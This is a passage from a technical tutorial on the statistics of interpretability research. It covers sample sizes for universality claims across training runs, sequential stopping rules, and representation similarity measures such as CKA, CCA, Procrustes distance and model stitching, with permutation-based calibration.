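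A chemist doesn't need 59 samples to find a compound's melting point, because theory and long experience indicate that all pure samples melt at the same temperature. If theory gave equally good reason to expect that a training recipe always leads to one mechanism, as few as five training runs might be enough to confirm it.

Suppose a researcher gives some credence to *p* being exactly 1 and spreads the rest evenly over all values from 0 to 1. Five agreeing runs change the credence in *p* = 1 as follows.

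| Credence that *p* = 1 before the runs | Credence that *p* = 1 after five agreeing runs | Probability that *p* is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 26% |
| 10% | 40% | 56% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

A researcher must start about 70% sure that the mechanism is universal for five runs to give a 95% probability that *p* is at least 95%. If the researcher starts 50% sure, ten runs are enough, compared with 58 under the uniform prior. A good theory can therefore save a lot of training, but the same five runs won't convince a reader who starts only 10% sure.

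A prior can also be expressed as a number of imaginary past runs. Reducing the number of runs from 58 to five is justified only if the theory supports the claim as strongly as 53 successful runs would.

The theory would have to apply to networks as people actually train them. A proof about infinitely wide networks, or about training in infinitely small steps, needs a further argument before it applies to a particular training recipe. The theory would also have to rule out other mechanisms, so it isn't enough to prove that one mechanism solves the task or is the simplest that does. For a 95% claim, the theory must imply that fewer than 5% of combinations of starting weights and data order lead to a different mechanism. It would also have to be as detailed as the equivalence criterion. A theory that all runs converge on one algorithm gives no reason to expect that they implement it with the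 same components.

A weaker theory could also make a single run strong evidence. It might imply that the recipe determines the mechanism without predicting which one, so that *p* is always close to 0 or close to 1. The chemist holds this view before the first measurement, and a U-shaped prior expresses it.

Researchers can test that assumption with the many-recipe design described earlier. If all four runs agreed for each of 14 recipes drawn from a stated range, the chance that four runs of another recipe from that range also agree would be at least 81%, with 95% confidence. This result would support a U-shaped prior for a fifteenth recipe without counting that recipe's own runs twice, because the evidence comes from other recipes.

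For narrow criteria, the existing evidence counts against a prior that favors universality. The parity networks needed different numbers of units even though they shared a training recipe. Kim and colleagues mention a theory that several features can each be good enough, which also predicts variation between runs. A theoretical prior is more plausible for broad claims about the algorithm, but a researcher who uses one should also report the result under the uniform prior, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the runs.

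### Comparing two recipes

Three runs per recipe are too few to show that two recipes differ using the most cautious tests. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, ranks all the runs on some measurement and checks whether one recipe's runs tend to rank higher. With three runs per recipe, there are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the recipes, all equally likely if the recipes do not differ. The most extreme result is that one recipe takes the top three ranks. This can happen in two ways, one for each recipe, so the two-sided p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no difference) cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10.

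*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a language model to find and repair errors in computer code, with three runs of each. On all four measures, the worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one, and the gap between the averages was 7 to 12 times the spread between runs. The exact Mann–Whitney test still gave a p-value of 0.10 each time, the lowest two-sided value possible with three runs per method. Welch's t-test, which uses the size of the gap as well as the order of the results, gave between 0.003 and 0.008 on the same data. But it assumes that the results follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check this.

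When each run either has the mechanism or lacks it, there is no gap size for a test to use. Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for such counts, and it also gives a p-value of 0.10 if all three runs of recipe A have the mechanism and none of the three runs of recipe B do. With four runs of each recipe, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Pairing runs by seed doesn't remove the problem. A two-sided sign test counts how many pairs favour each side, and *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) points out that four matched pairs cannot reach 0.05 on this test even if all four favour the same side. The test needs at least six pairs.

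Being able to reach significance is different from being likely to. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two shares, the usual approximation to the number of runs per recipe is

n ≈ 7.85 × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)².

Distinguishing 95% from 80% takes about 73 runs per recipe, and distinguishing 95% from 90% takes about 430. The formula becomes unreliable when n is small. For 95% against 50%, it gives 12 runs per recipe, but Fisher's test has 59% power with 12 runs and needs 17 to reach 80%. *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable* (2019) warns of the same problem with the Mann–Whitney test and calculates that test's power by simulation. With small samples, a researcher should also simulate many studies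 with the assumed shares and count how often the test detects the difference.

Choosing the number of runs for a measurement such as accuracy requires an estimate of how much it varies between runs, and a small pilot study gives a poor estimate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They calculated from the spread of the three scores that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. But three runs narrow the standard deviation only to between 2.3 and 27.7 points, and putting those values in the same formula gives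 anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per recipe.

To show that two recipes produce a mechanism equally often, a researcher tests the difference against the margin stated in advance. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends computing a 95% confidence interval for the difference and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Claiming that a new recipe is not much worse than an old one requires only that the interval stay above the lower margin.

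A researcher might claim that induction heads form early equally often in two sizes of Pythia, to within 10 percentage points. With ten seeds of each size, the true shares could still differ by about 31 points even if the heads formed early in every run. With 36 runs of each size and no exceptions, the difference would have to be below 10 points. If the true share is 95% for both sizes, exceptions are likely, and the researcher needs about 100 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within 10 points.

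### Stopping early

Training is expensive, so researchers like to look at the results as they arrive. They can always safely stop once a claim has failed. In a 59-run study that allows no exceptions, the claim fails at the first exception. If the true share of runs with the mechanism is 80%, that exception arrives after five runs on average, so refuting a false claim of universality usually takes few runs.

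Changing the target number of runs after an exception raises the risk of accepting a false claim. Suppose a researcher plans 59 runs, finds one exception and extends the study to 93, because 93 runs with one exception would also support the 95% claim. Each rule alone has an error rate just under 5%, but using both gives a false claim two chances to pass. If *p* is exactly 95%, the researcher has a 7.5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is higher. Allowing a further extension to 124 runs with two exceptions raises this to 9.3%.

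A researcher can keep the total error at 5% by dividing it between the two looks in advance. For example, they could train 72 runs and accept the 95% claim if there are no exceptions. If there is exactly one, they train 26 more and accept the claim if all of those have the mechanism. If they find two or more exceptions at any point, they stop and the claim fails. At *p* = 95%, the claim is accepted at the first look 2.5% of the time and at the second another 2.5%. If *p* is really 99%, this plan succeeds 76% of the time, the same as a fixed study of 93 runs with one exception allowed, and needs at most 81 runs on average.

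The researcher can also check the results after every run. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.04) for each run that has the mechanism and by 0.01/0.05 (0.2) for each run that lacks it, and accept the 95% claim if the score ever reaches 20. If *p* is 95%, the multipliers average 1, since 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If *p* is lower, the multipliers average less than 1, and the same limit holds. The error rate is therefore at most 5% however often the researcher checks, and they can stop or continue for any reason, including a shortage of funds.

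This is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It takes 73 runs to reach 20 with no exceptions, 113 with one and 153 with two, compared with 59, 93 and 124 in fixed designs. It needs more runs because it lets the researcher check the results at any time. The 0.99 in the multipliers is the researcher's guess at the true share, which they have to choose before starting. A bad guess makes the test slower but doesn't raise its error rate.

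### What the calculations assume

The bounds require independent runs from the stated population. Suppose a researcher trains 60 networks, using six data orders with ten sets of starting weights each, and all 60 have the mechanism. If the runs are independent, the bound is 95%. But if the data order decides which mechanism forms, the study has sampled only six independent cases, and the bound is 61%. By the same reasoning, runs that branch from one checkpoint may together count as only one run from scratch.

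Krishnamachari describes a common version of this mistake, in which someone simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. The interpretability equivalent is to count attention heads, checkpoints or test inputs from one network as if they were separate runs. Such large samples do support claims about that network. Kirouane and Petrocheilos sampled 1,000 outputs from their model before fine-tuning and found no reasoning in Greek, so by the rule of three the true rate was below 0.3%. That limit applies to the model they tested, not to one retrained from a new seed.

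The seed numbers don't have to be random, so seeds 1 to 59 are fine as long as the researcher reports every run. But a model that a lab released because it was the best of several is not a random draw, and combining it with runs from new seeds gives a slightly biased sample. Differences in hardware can matter too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one run of each method used four chips and the other two runs used two. They found that this changed the share of programs repaired by at most 0.15 percentage points, while the methods differed by at least 4.2.

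The calculations also assume that the verdict on each run is correct. If the method for identifying the mechanism would find it in any network, 59 unanimous verdicts carry no information about *p*.

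## Choosing a measure of similarity between networks

To bound *p*, researchers must first classify each run. If they can specify the mechanism they are looking for, they can test each network for it. Often they can't, so they compare networks in pairs using a similarity measure, a formula that scores how alike two networks' internal activity or components are. Each measure ignores some differences between networks, so researchers who choose a measure also choose an equivalence criterion, sometimes without noticing.

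### Two tables of activity

Most measures compare the activity of one layer in each network on the same N inputs. The recorded activity forms two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y describe the same input, but column 5 of X has no particular connection to column 5 of Y, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Researchers usually subtract the mean from each column first, and the formulas below assume this.

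Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, reviewed more than 30 measures of this kind. They list the changes to a matrix that a measure may ignore: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the activity, multiplying everything by one number, adding a constant to each unit, and applying an invertible linear map, which mixes the units in a way that another linear map can undo. Reordering is a special case of rotation or reflection, and rotations and reflections are invertible linear maps, so a measure that ignores every invertible linear map also ignores the other two. The right choice depends on what the units mean. In some word representations, for example, one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", so treating a rotated version as equivalent would make no sense.

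A toy example shows how much the choice of similarity measure matters. Suppose three networks each read two switches, s and t, which are +1 when up and −1 when down. Each network stores their values in a layer of two units.

| Switches (s, t) | Plain network (2s, t) | Rotated network (2s − t, 2s + t) | Stretched network (s, 2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
| +1, −1 | 2, −1 | 3, 1 | 1, −2 |
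| −1, +1 | −2, 1 | −3, −1 | −1, 2 |
| −1, −1 | −2, −1 | −1, −3 | −1, −2 |

Turning the plain network's four points by 45 degrees and enlarging them gives the rotated network. Halving the values of the plain network's first unit and doubling those of its second gives the stretched network. All three layers encode the states of both switches, so with suitable weights the next layer could produce the same answers from any of them.

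### Pairing individual units

The most literal approach matches each unit in one network with a unit in the other. Li and colleagues did this in 2015 using correlations. If d is the number of units and π(j) is the partner of unit j, the score is

(1/d) Σ<sub>j</sub> corr(X<sub>j</sub>, Y<sub>π(j)</sub>),

for the pairing π that makes the sum largest. The score doesn't depend on the order of the units, or on the scale or average of each unit, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale or average. The plain and stretched networks therefore match perfectly. The plain and rotated networks score only 0.67, because each rotated unit mixes both switches. One pair of units correlates at 0.89 and the other at 0.45.

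Li and colleagues also used a looser version, in which several units may share a partner. The result can then depend on which network the matching starts from. Both rotated units correlate best with the plain network's first unit, so the average is 0.89 when matching starts from the rotated network and 0.67 when it starts from the plain one. The higher figure is misleading because neither rotated unit has the plain network's second unit as its partner.

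Pairing units can badly underestimate similarity when networks spread features over several units. Maximum matching similarity, a measure from 2018, allows for this by finding the largest sets of units in the two layers such that weighted combinations of the units in each set can approximate every unit in the other. The score is the share of all units that belong to these sets. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that these sets were very small in intermediate layers.

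### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted combinations of units instead of single units. It looks for weights u and v that make the combinations Xu and Yv correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xu, Yv).

It then finds further pairs of combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of these correlations. Invertible linear maps don't change the score, so the rotated and stretched networks both score 1.00 against the plain one. The argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer's weights can undo them.

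Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps will generally give every pair of networks the same score. With 1,000 inputs and 2,000 units, for example, CCA would typically report a perfect match between a trained network and an untrained one, because some linear combination of that many units can reproduce any pattern across the inputs. CCA also weights all directions equally, even when one carries only noise and another carries most of the activity.

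To reduce the noise, SVCCA discards the directions in which the activity varies least, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to the rest. Rotating or uniformly scaling the activity still doesn't change the result, but stretching it unevenly can change which directions are kept.

To test these measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. SVCCA identified that layer at most 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Their own measure, described next, succeeded 99.3% of the time. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. The test assumes that layers at the same depth correspond across runs, which is part of what a universality claim has to establish. A high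 success rate can therefore show that a measure responds to depth, but not that two runs use the same mechanism.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs. The matrix XXᵀ lists how similarly a layer responds to every pair of inputs, and CKA measures how well this list agrees with the other network's list. The usual version, linear CKA, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

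where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. A score of 1 means that the two lists agree up to a constant factor.

Linear CKA is unchanged by rotation, reordering and uniform scaling, so the plain and rotated networks score 1.00. For the plain and stretched networks, XᵀY, XᵀX and YᵀY are diagonal matrices with entries (8, 8), (16, 4) and (4, 16), so CKA is (8² + 8²) / (16² + 4²) = 0.47. The score is low because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the activity varies most, and the two networks vary most with different switches.

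### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance comes from rotating one network's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible and measuring what is left over. After scaling X and Y so that the squared entries of each add up to 1, the squared distance is

D² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖<sub>*</sub>,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖M‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the singular values of M (the factors by which M stretches space in its main directions). Zero means a perfect fit and 2 means nothing in common.

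The distance between the plain and rotated networks is 0. For the plain and stretched networks, the singular values before scaling are 8 and 8, and the squared entries of each matrix add up to 20, so D² is 2 − 2 × 16/20 = 0.40. Procrustes ignores the same differences as linear CKA but weights the remaining ones more evenly. It counts two networks as different if they hold the same information with different amounts of variance. It also ignores rotation, even in layers where rotation matters because individual units have distinct functions.

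### Nearest-neighbor overlap

Nearest-neighbor measures ask whether two networks place the same inputs close together. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the k inputs closest to input i in each network, the overlap is

(1/Nk) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ|.

With k = 1, the plain and rotated networks overlap completely. The plain and stretched networks don't overlap at all, because each input's nearest neighbor has the same setting of s in the plain network but the same setting of t in the stretched one.

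In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ranked several such criteria by strength. If two networks agree on all distances between inputs, they also agree on every input's neighbors, but the reverse does not hold. Distorting all the distances while keeping their order leaves the neighbors the same but can lower CKA. The same two networks can therefore pass a test based on neighbors and fail one based on CKA.

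The overlap also depends on k and N. If N grows while k stays fixed, each input's nearest neighbors get closer, so the measure compares finer detail. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of a reported collapse in overlap between vision and language models to this effect. In their tests with sentence encoders, the overlap stayed roughly stable when k grew in proportion to N. Readers can't interpret a reported overlap without knowing both k and N. Even networks with a high overlap may still arrange inputs that are far apart differently.

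### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activity. The researcher joins the early layers of one network, g₁, to the later layers of another, h₂, with a small layer, S, so that the combined network computes h₂(S(g₁(x))). The researcher then trains S and keeps all other weights fixed. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the second network on its own, the second network's later layers can use the first network's activity.

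Stitching ignores differences that S can undo or that the later layers don't use. If S is linear, the rotated and stretched networks both fit the plain network's later layers perfectly. A stitched network's accuracy is easy to interpret, whereas CKA values have no intuitive meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out.

The result depends on how the researcher trains S. The researcher can train it to match the second network's activity as closely as possible. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses the quality of such a least-squares fit as a similarity score in its own right. The researcher can instead train S to make the final answers correct. This ignores harmless differences in activity, but S may then do part of the task itself, or give correct answers through activity that the second network would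 never produce. If S is flexible enough, it can make very different networks appear compatible, much as unlimited alignment maps do. Stitching is also directional, since a network that keeps more information than its partner may work as the front half but not as the back half.

The choice of inputs matters too. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* compares CKA and stitching on artificial images designed to produce the same activity in the front network as real test images do. The two measures gave substantially different results in some of these tests.

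The three toy networks show how far the measures can disagree.

| Measure | Plain and rotated | Plain and stretched |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one pairing, average correlation | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CCA, average correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Procrustes, squared distance (0 is a perfect fit) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Overlap of the single nearest neighbor | 100% | 0% |
| Stitching with a linear layer | Perfect | Perfect |

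All of these results are correct. Pairing shows that the stretched network is closer to the plain one, CKA shows that the rotated network is closer, and CCA shows no difference between the three.

### Testing the measures against known differences

Nobody knows exactly how similar two real networks are, but researchers can test a measure by changing a network's activity in ways whose effects they know. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving a subset of points far enough in one direction usually makes the CKA between the original and altered activity very low. Such a move doesn't affect the next layer if the direction is orthogonal to that layer's weights.

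One experiment tested CKA on an image classifier's activity for 10,000 images. It shifted the points for all the images in one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activity fell almost to zero, even though a single linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one of the 10,000 points also made CKA drop sharply, although that point had to move much further.

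Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before the change. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, with an accuracy of 85.4% or 85.5%. They also made the grid of scores form pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and accuracy never fell below 85.3%. They accept that such deliberate changes may never occur in many applications, but outliers do arise naturally. In earlier work that they cite, a few dominant inputs accounted for the high CKA between the later layers of large models.

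CKA can also be high when networks have learned different things. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image network with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the early layers, even though the filters (the patterns those layers detect) looked completely different. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity to untrained networks, so the size of this problem seems to depend on the set-up.

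Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a layer can do. They took the last layer of BERT and removed directions from its activity, starting with those along which it varied least. At each stage they trained a simple classifier to tell positive sentences from negative ones using what remained. They counted a change as detectable once the measured distance it produced exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models with different seeds.

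| Measure | Directions removed before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, weighted by importance | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any removal, against 50% for guessing. It had lost more than half of that 30-point advantage by the time CKA changed.

CKA can miss the loss of many low-variance directions. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 10 and a hundred directions with a variance of 0.1 each, so that the small directions hold half the total variance. If all hundred are removed, the CKA between the original layer and the reduced one is still 0.995, because CKA squares the variances before adding them. Procrustes adds them without squaring and gives a squared distance of 0.59.

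The weighted version of CCA detected the removal earliest but failed a different test, scoring layer 7 of one BERT model as closer to every other layer in the same model than to layer 7 of a model with another seed. Ding and colleagues also checked, on a larger set of comparisons, whether larger distances went with larger differences in function. Procrustes did consistently well. But for one set of networks that differed in how well they handled unusual data, no measure predicted the differences better than chance. Procrustes is therefore a good default for comparing overall geometry, but it can miss differences that matter outside the test data.

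### Networks with more features than units

CKA can also miss features that two networks share. Many networks seem to store more features than they have units, a condition called superposition. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions overlap because there are too many to all be perpendicular to each other.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) works out how superposition affects CKA. The activity of a network's d units is Az, where z lists the strengths of F features for one input and A is a d × F matrix. When the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA depends only on each network's AᵀA, which records how much every pair of features overlaps. If two networks pack the same features into their units independently and at random, their overlaps match only by chance, and CKA is roughly d/F when d is much smaller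 than F. Two such networks that pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units each would score about 0.1.

Such packing need not destroy information. If only a few features are active at once and there are enough units, another network can recover every feature exactly. The low score reflects how the networks store the features rather than which features they have. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that pairs of networks sharing only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but packed them more tightly.

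They recommend comparing the features themselves. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Comparing these features recovered much of the lost similarity in simulated data. It also gave higher scores than comparing the raw activity for most of the pairs of pretrained image models and layers they tested. However, they trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, so that both models shared one set of features, which may explain some of the improvement. Autoencoders trained separately can find different features, even when the data is identical.

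The d/F result assumes that the two networks pack their features independently, which might not be true of runs of the same recipe. If one network's packing is a rotated copy of the other's, AᵀA is the same for both and superposition does not lower CKA.

### Whether a rotation counts as a difference

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues that training runs differ in just this way. Whether a rotation is a real difference depends on the part of the network. Within a hidden layer, reordering the units is harmless, but a rotation generally isn't, because σ acts on each unit separately, so rotating before σ gives a different result from rotating after it. But transformers pass information between layers through the residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output, and no σ acts on the stream. Apart from some details of how the model rescales the numbers, rotating the stream doesn't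 change the model's output if all the weights that read from or write to it are rotated to match.

Jordan McCann compared nine seeds of Pythia-70m by training a sparse autoencoder on one seed and using it to reconstruct the residual stream of the others. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Without correction, the average score was negative in most layers and as low as −2.11. After a single Procrustes rotation for each pair of models and layer, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

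The average distance of these rotations from no rotation at all was 31.99, almost the same as the distance of about 32.00 expected for a random rotation in a space of that size. Reordering the units would not have been enough, since even the closest reordering was 29.6 away from the fitted rotation. Someone who compared these models unit by unit would therefore conclude that they had little in common, even though a comparison that allowed rotations might lead them to call the models nearly universal.

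The other results suggest a more modest conclusion, that the networks have a similar overall geometry and some shared features, but not components that do the same jobs. In a toy transformer that McCann also studied, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise with scores of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same averages and correlations as the real activity. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that two models' activity has the same overall shape. Individual features matched less well. Even after rotation, a feature's strength in one Pythia seed correlated with its strength in another at an average of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. McCann also disabled each component of the toy transformer and measured how much the loss rose. These increases correlated between seeds at only 0.52 to 0.69.

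Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann reports that feature directions from autoencoders trained on different Pythia seeds matched before rotation, with average best-match cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means the same direction). If the two spaces differed by a random rotation, the best match among several thousand directions would have a cosine of about 0.2, so one of the two findings probably needs another explanation.

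The study is also small and the work of one independent researcher. In an online summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim that the rotations are uniformly random, and says that a pair of large models for which rotation brought no improvement would refute the account.

### Similar activity and shared mechanisms

Similarity measures compare the representations in two layers. A mechanism also includes how the network computed those representations and how later layers use them. The odd-or-even task shows how easily two networks can have similar representations but different mechanisms.

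Suppose the flipper and the counter described earlier read all eight strings of three binary digits, and the counter keeps its total in one unit. A second counter has four units, one for each total from 0 to 3, and switches on the unit for the current total. After the last digit, before the counters check whether the total is odd, linear CKA gives the following scores.

| Pair | Same algorithm? | CKA |
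|---|---|---|
| Flipper and one-unit counter | No | 0.00 |
| One-unit counter and four-unit counter | Yes | 0.43 |
| Flipper and four-unit counter | No | 0.71 |

Two networks with different algorithms score highest, and the two counters score much lower. If the researcher instead compares the layers that hold the final answers, every pair scores 1.00, because those answers are the same in every network.

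A high similarity score is weak evidence that two networks share a mechanism. They may compute the same quantity in different ways, or both may store a quantity that only one of them uses. Both may also reflect obvious similarities among the inputs, which is one reason to compare every score with a null baseline (the score that networks with no real correspondence would get).

A low score is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, since networks can carry out the same steps while storing information differently. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), for example, SVCCA and CKA scores on three tasks grouped recurrent networks by architecture. The scores alone can't show whether the architectures compute differently or only arrange the same quantities differently.

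Differences in output are more informative. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, their activity must differ in some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks whose activity differs can still behave the same, as the flipper and the counters show. Even matching outputs may mean only that the test inputs were easy.

Researchers can establish a shared mechanism only by intervening, for instance with a transplant test. Similarity measures are still useful for finding parts of two networks that may correspond, and for claims only about what the networks represent. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it captures.

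| Claim about two runs | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units do the same job | One-to-one pairing of units | Units that activate together may still do different jobs |
| They have the same features, possibly in rotated directions | Sparse autoencoders and a Procrustes rotation, then a comparison of each feature's activity | Good reconstruction alone doesn't show that the features match |
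| The same information is available to a linear layer | CCA or SVCCA | Needs many more inputs than units |
| The layers arrange the inputs in the same overall way | Procrustes distance, with linear CKA as a second measure | Outliers and superposition can lower CKA |
| The layers place the same inputs close together | Nearest-neighbor overlap | Depends on k and N |
| One network's later layers can use the other's activity | Stitching with a linear layer | The added layer may do part of the task |
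| They use the same algorithm or circuit | None of these alone; requires interventions | Similar activity can come from different algorithms |

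## Turning similarity scores into evidence

A similarity score means little without a null baseline. Suppose linear CKA gives a score of 0.8 for a pair of layers from two training runs. If each layer has 4,096 units and the researcher used 1,024 inputs, two layers of independent random noise would also score about 0.80. With 64 units per layer, noise would score only 0.06, and 0.8 would be strong evidence of a relationship.

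### What the score would have been by chance

For the simplest baseline, the researcher shuffles the rows of one network's activity and leaves the other's unchanged, so that one network's response to a dog might be compared with the other's response to a bridge. Shuffling removes only the correspondence between inputs, so each layer keeps its width and overall pattern of activity. The resulting score is what to expect from two layers with no relationship.

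Networks that see the same inputs easily beat that baseline. A wide layer of random weights roughly preserves how similar its inputs were, so two untrained networks may both represent two photographs of the sky as similar. This may be why Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks. To show that training made two networks alike, a researcher should also score pairs of untrained networks with the same architecture on the same inputs.

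A similarity score also needs a ceiling, which is the score the method gives when it compares a network with itself. For CKA the ceiling is always 1, apart from rounding, because a fixed network gives the same activity each time it sees an input. Other methods include steps that vary, such as training a stitching layer or a sparse autoencoder, so their ceiling can be lower. Researchers can measure it by repeating those steps on a single network. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same network share 60% of their features, and autoencoders trained on two different runs share 55%. The runs are then about as similar as the method can show. If the chance level is 5%, their score is (55 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 91%, of the way from chance to the ceiling.

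### Permutation calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) turns shuffling into a procedure that works with any similarity measure. The procedure has five steps for a measure with a maximum of 1.

1. Compute the score *s* with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle one network's inputs and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, with K at least 200.
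3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one. The threshold τ is the score 95% of the way up the list, which is the 191st of 201 when K is 200.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as *s*, add 1 and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value, and with 200 shuffles it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.
5. Report the calibrated score, (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

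A raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.71 if the threshold is 0.30, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.75. A perfect score stays at 1.

If the two layers are unrelated, the correct pairing is no different from any shuffle. Its score is then equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This argument requires interchangeable inputs. Frames from one video resemble each other, so if the inputs are ten frames from each of 100 videos, the researcher has to shuffle whole videos.

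The p-value applies only to the two networks compared, however many shuffles or inputs the researcher uses.

### Why wide layers score higher

Two unrelated layers have small accidental correlations between their units, and linear CKA sums the squares of these correlations. For two layers of independent noise with d units each, the chance score on n inputs is about d/(d + n − 1), according to the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

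| Units per layer | Chance CKA with 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA with 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.015 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

By contrast, the chance level for the overlap of nearest neighbors is k/(n − 1) at any width. That is about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbors among n = 1,024 inputs.

Activity in real layers varies along fewer directions than noise does. Shi and colleagues give the average linear CKA after shuffling as √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of directions in which the two layers' activity varies. If two layers of 4,096 units vary mostly along 50 directions, their chance score on 1,024 inputs is about 0.05, compared with 0.80 for noise. Because the baseline depends on more than layer width, the researcher has to measure it on the actual activity.

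Width also inflates the scores of layers that are related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for layers that combine a shared random signal with separate noise. If the signal is strong enough to give a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs, the expected score with 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs is about 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for pure noise. Calibration brings it back to roughly (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

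### Why the best of many layer pairs scores higher

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Even when all these scores are due to chance, the highest is usually well above a typical one.

Suppose the chance scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If F(x) is the probability that one score is below x, the probability that all M independent scores are below x is F(x)^M. As M grows, this probability shrinks, so the highest score tends to rise.

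| Layer pairs compared | Expected highest score by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 |

Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so these pairs behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and the real inflation is usually lower than in the table. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum of M chance scores exceeds their mean by at most a constant times σ√(ln M), where σ measures the spread of the scores. This bound holds even when the scores depend on each other.

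To correct for the search, the researcher has to repeat it on shuffled data. They shuffle the inputs, using the same shuffle for every layer of the second network, then recompute the scores for all the layer pairs and record the highest. Repeating this with new shuffles gives a distribution of chance maxima to compare with the real maximum. In simulations, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest score was still somewhat inflated if they calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the maximum.

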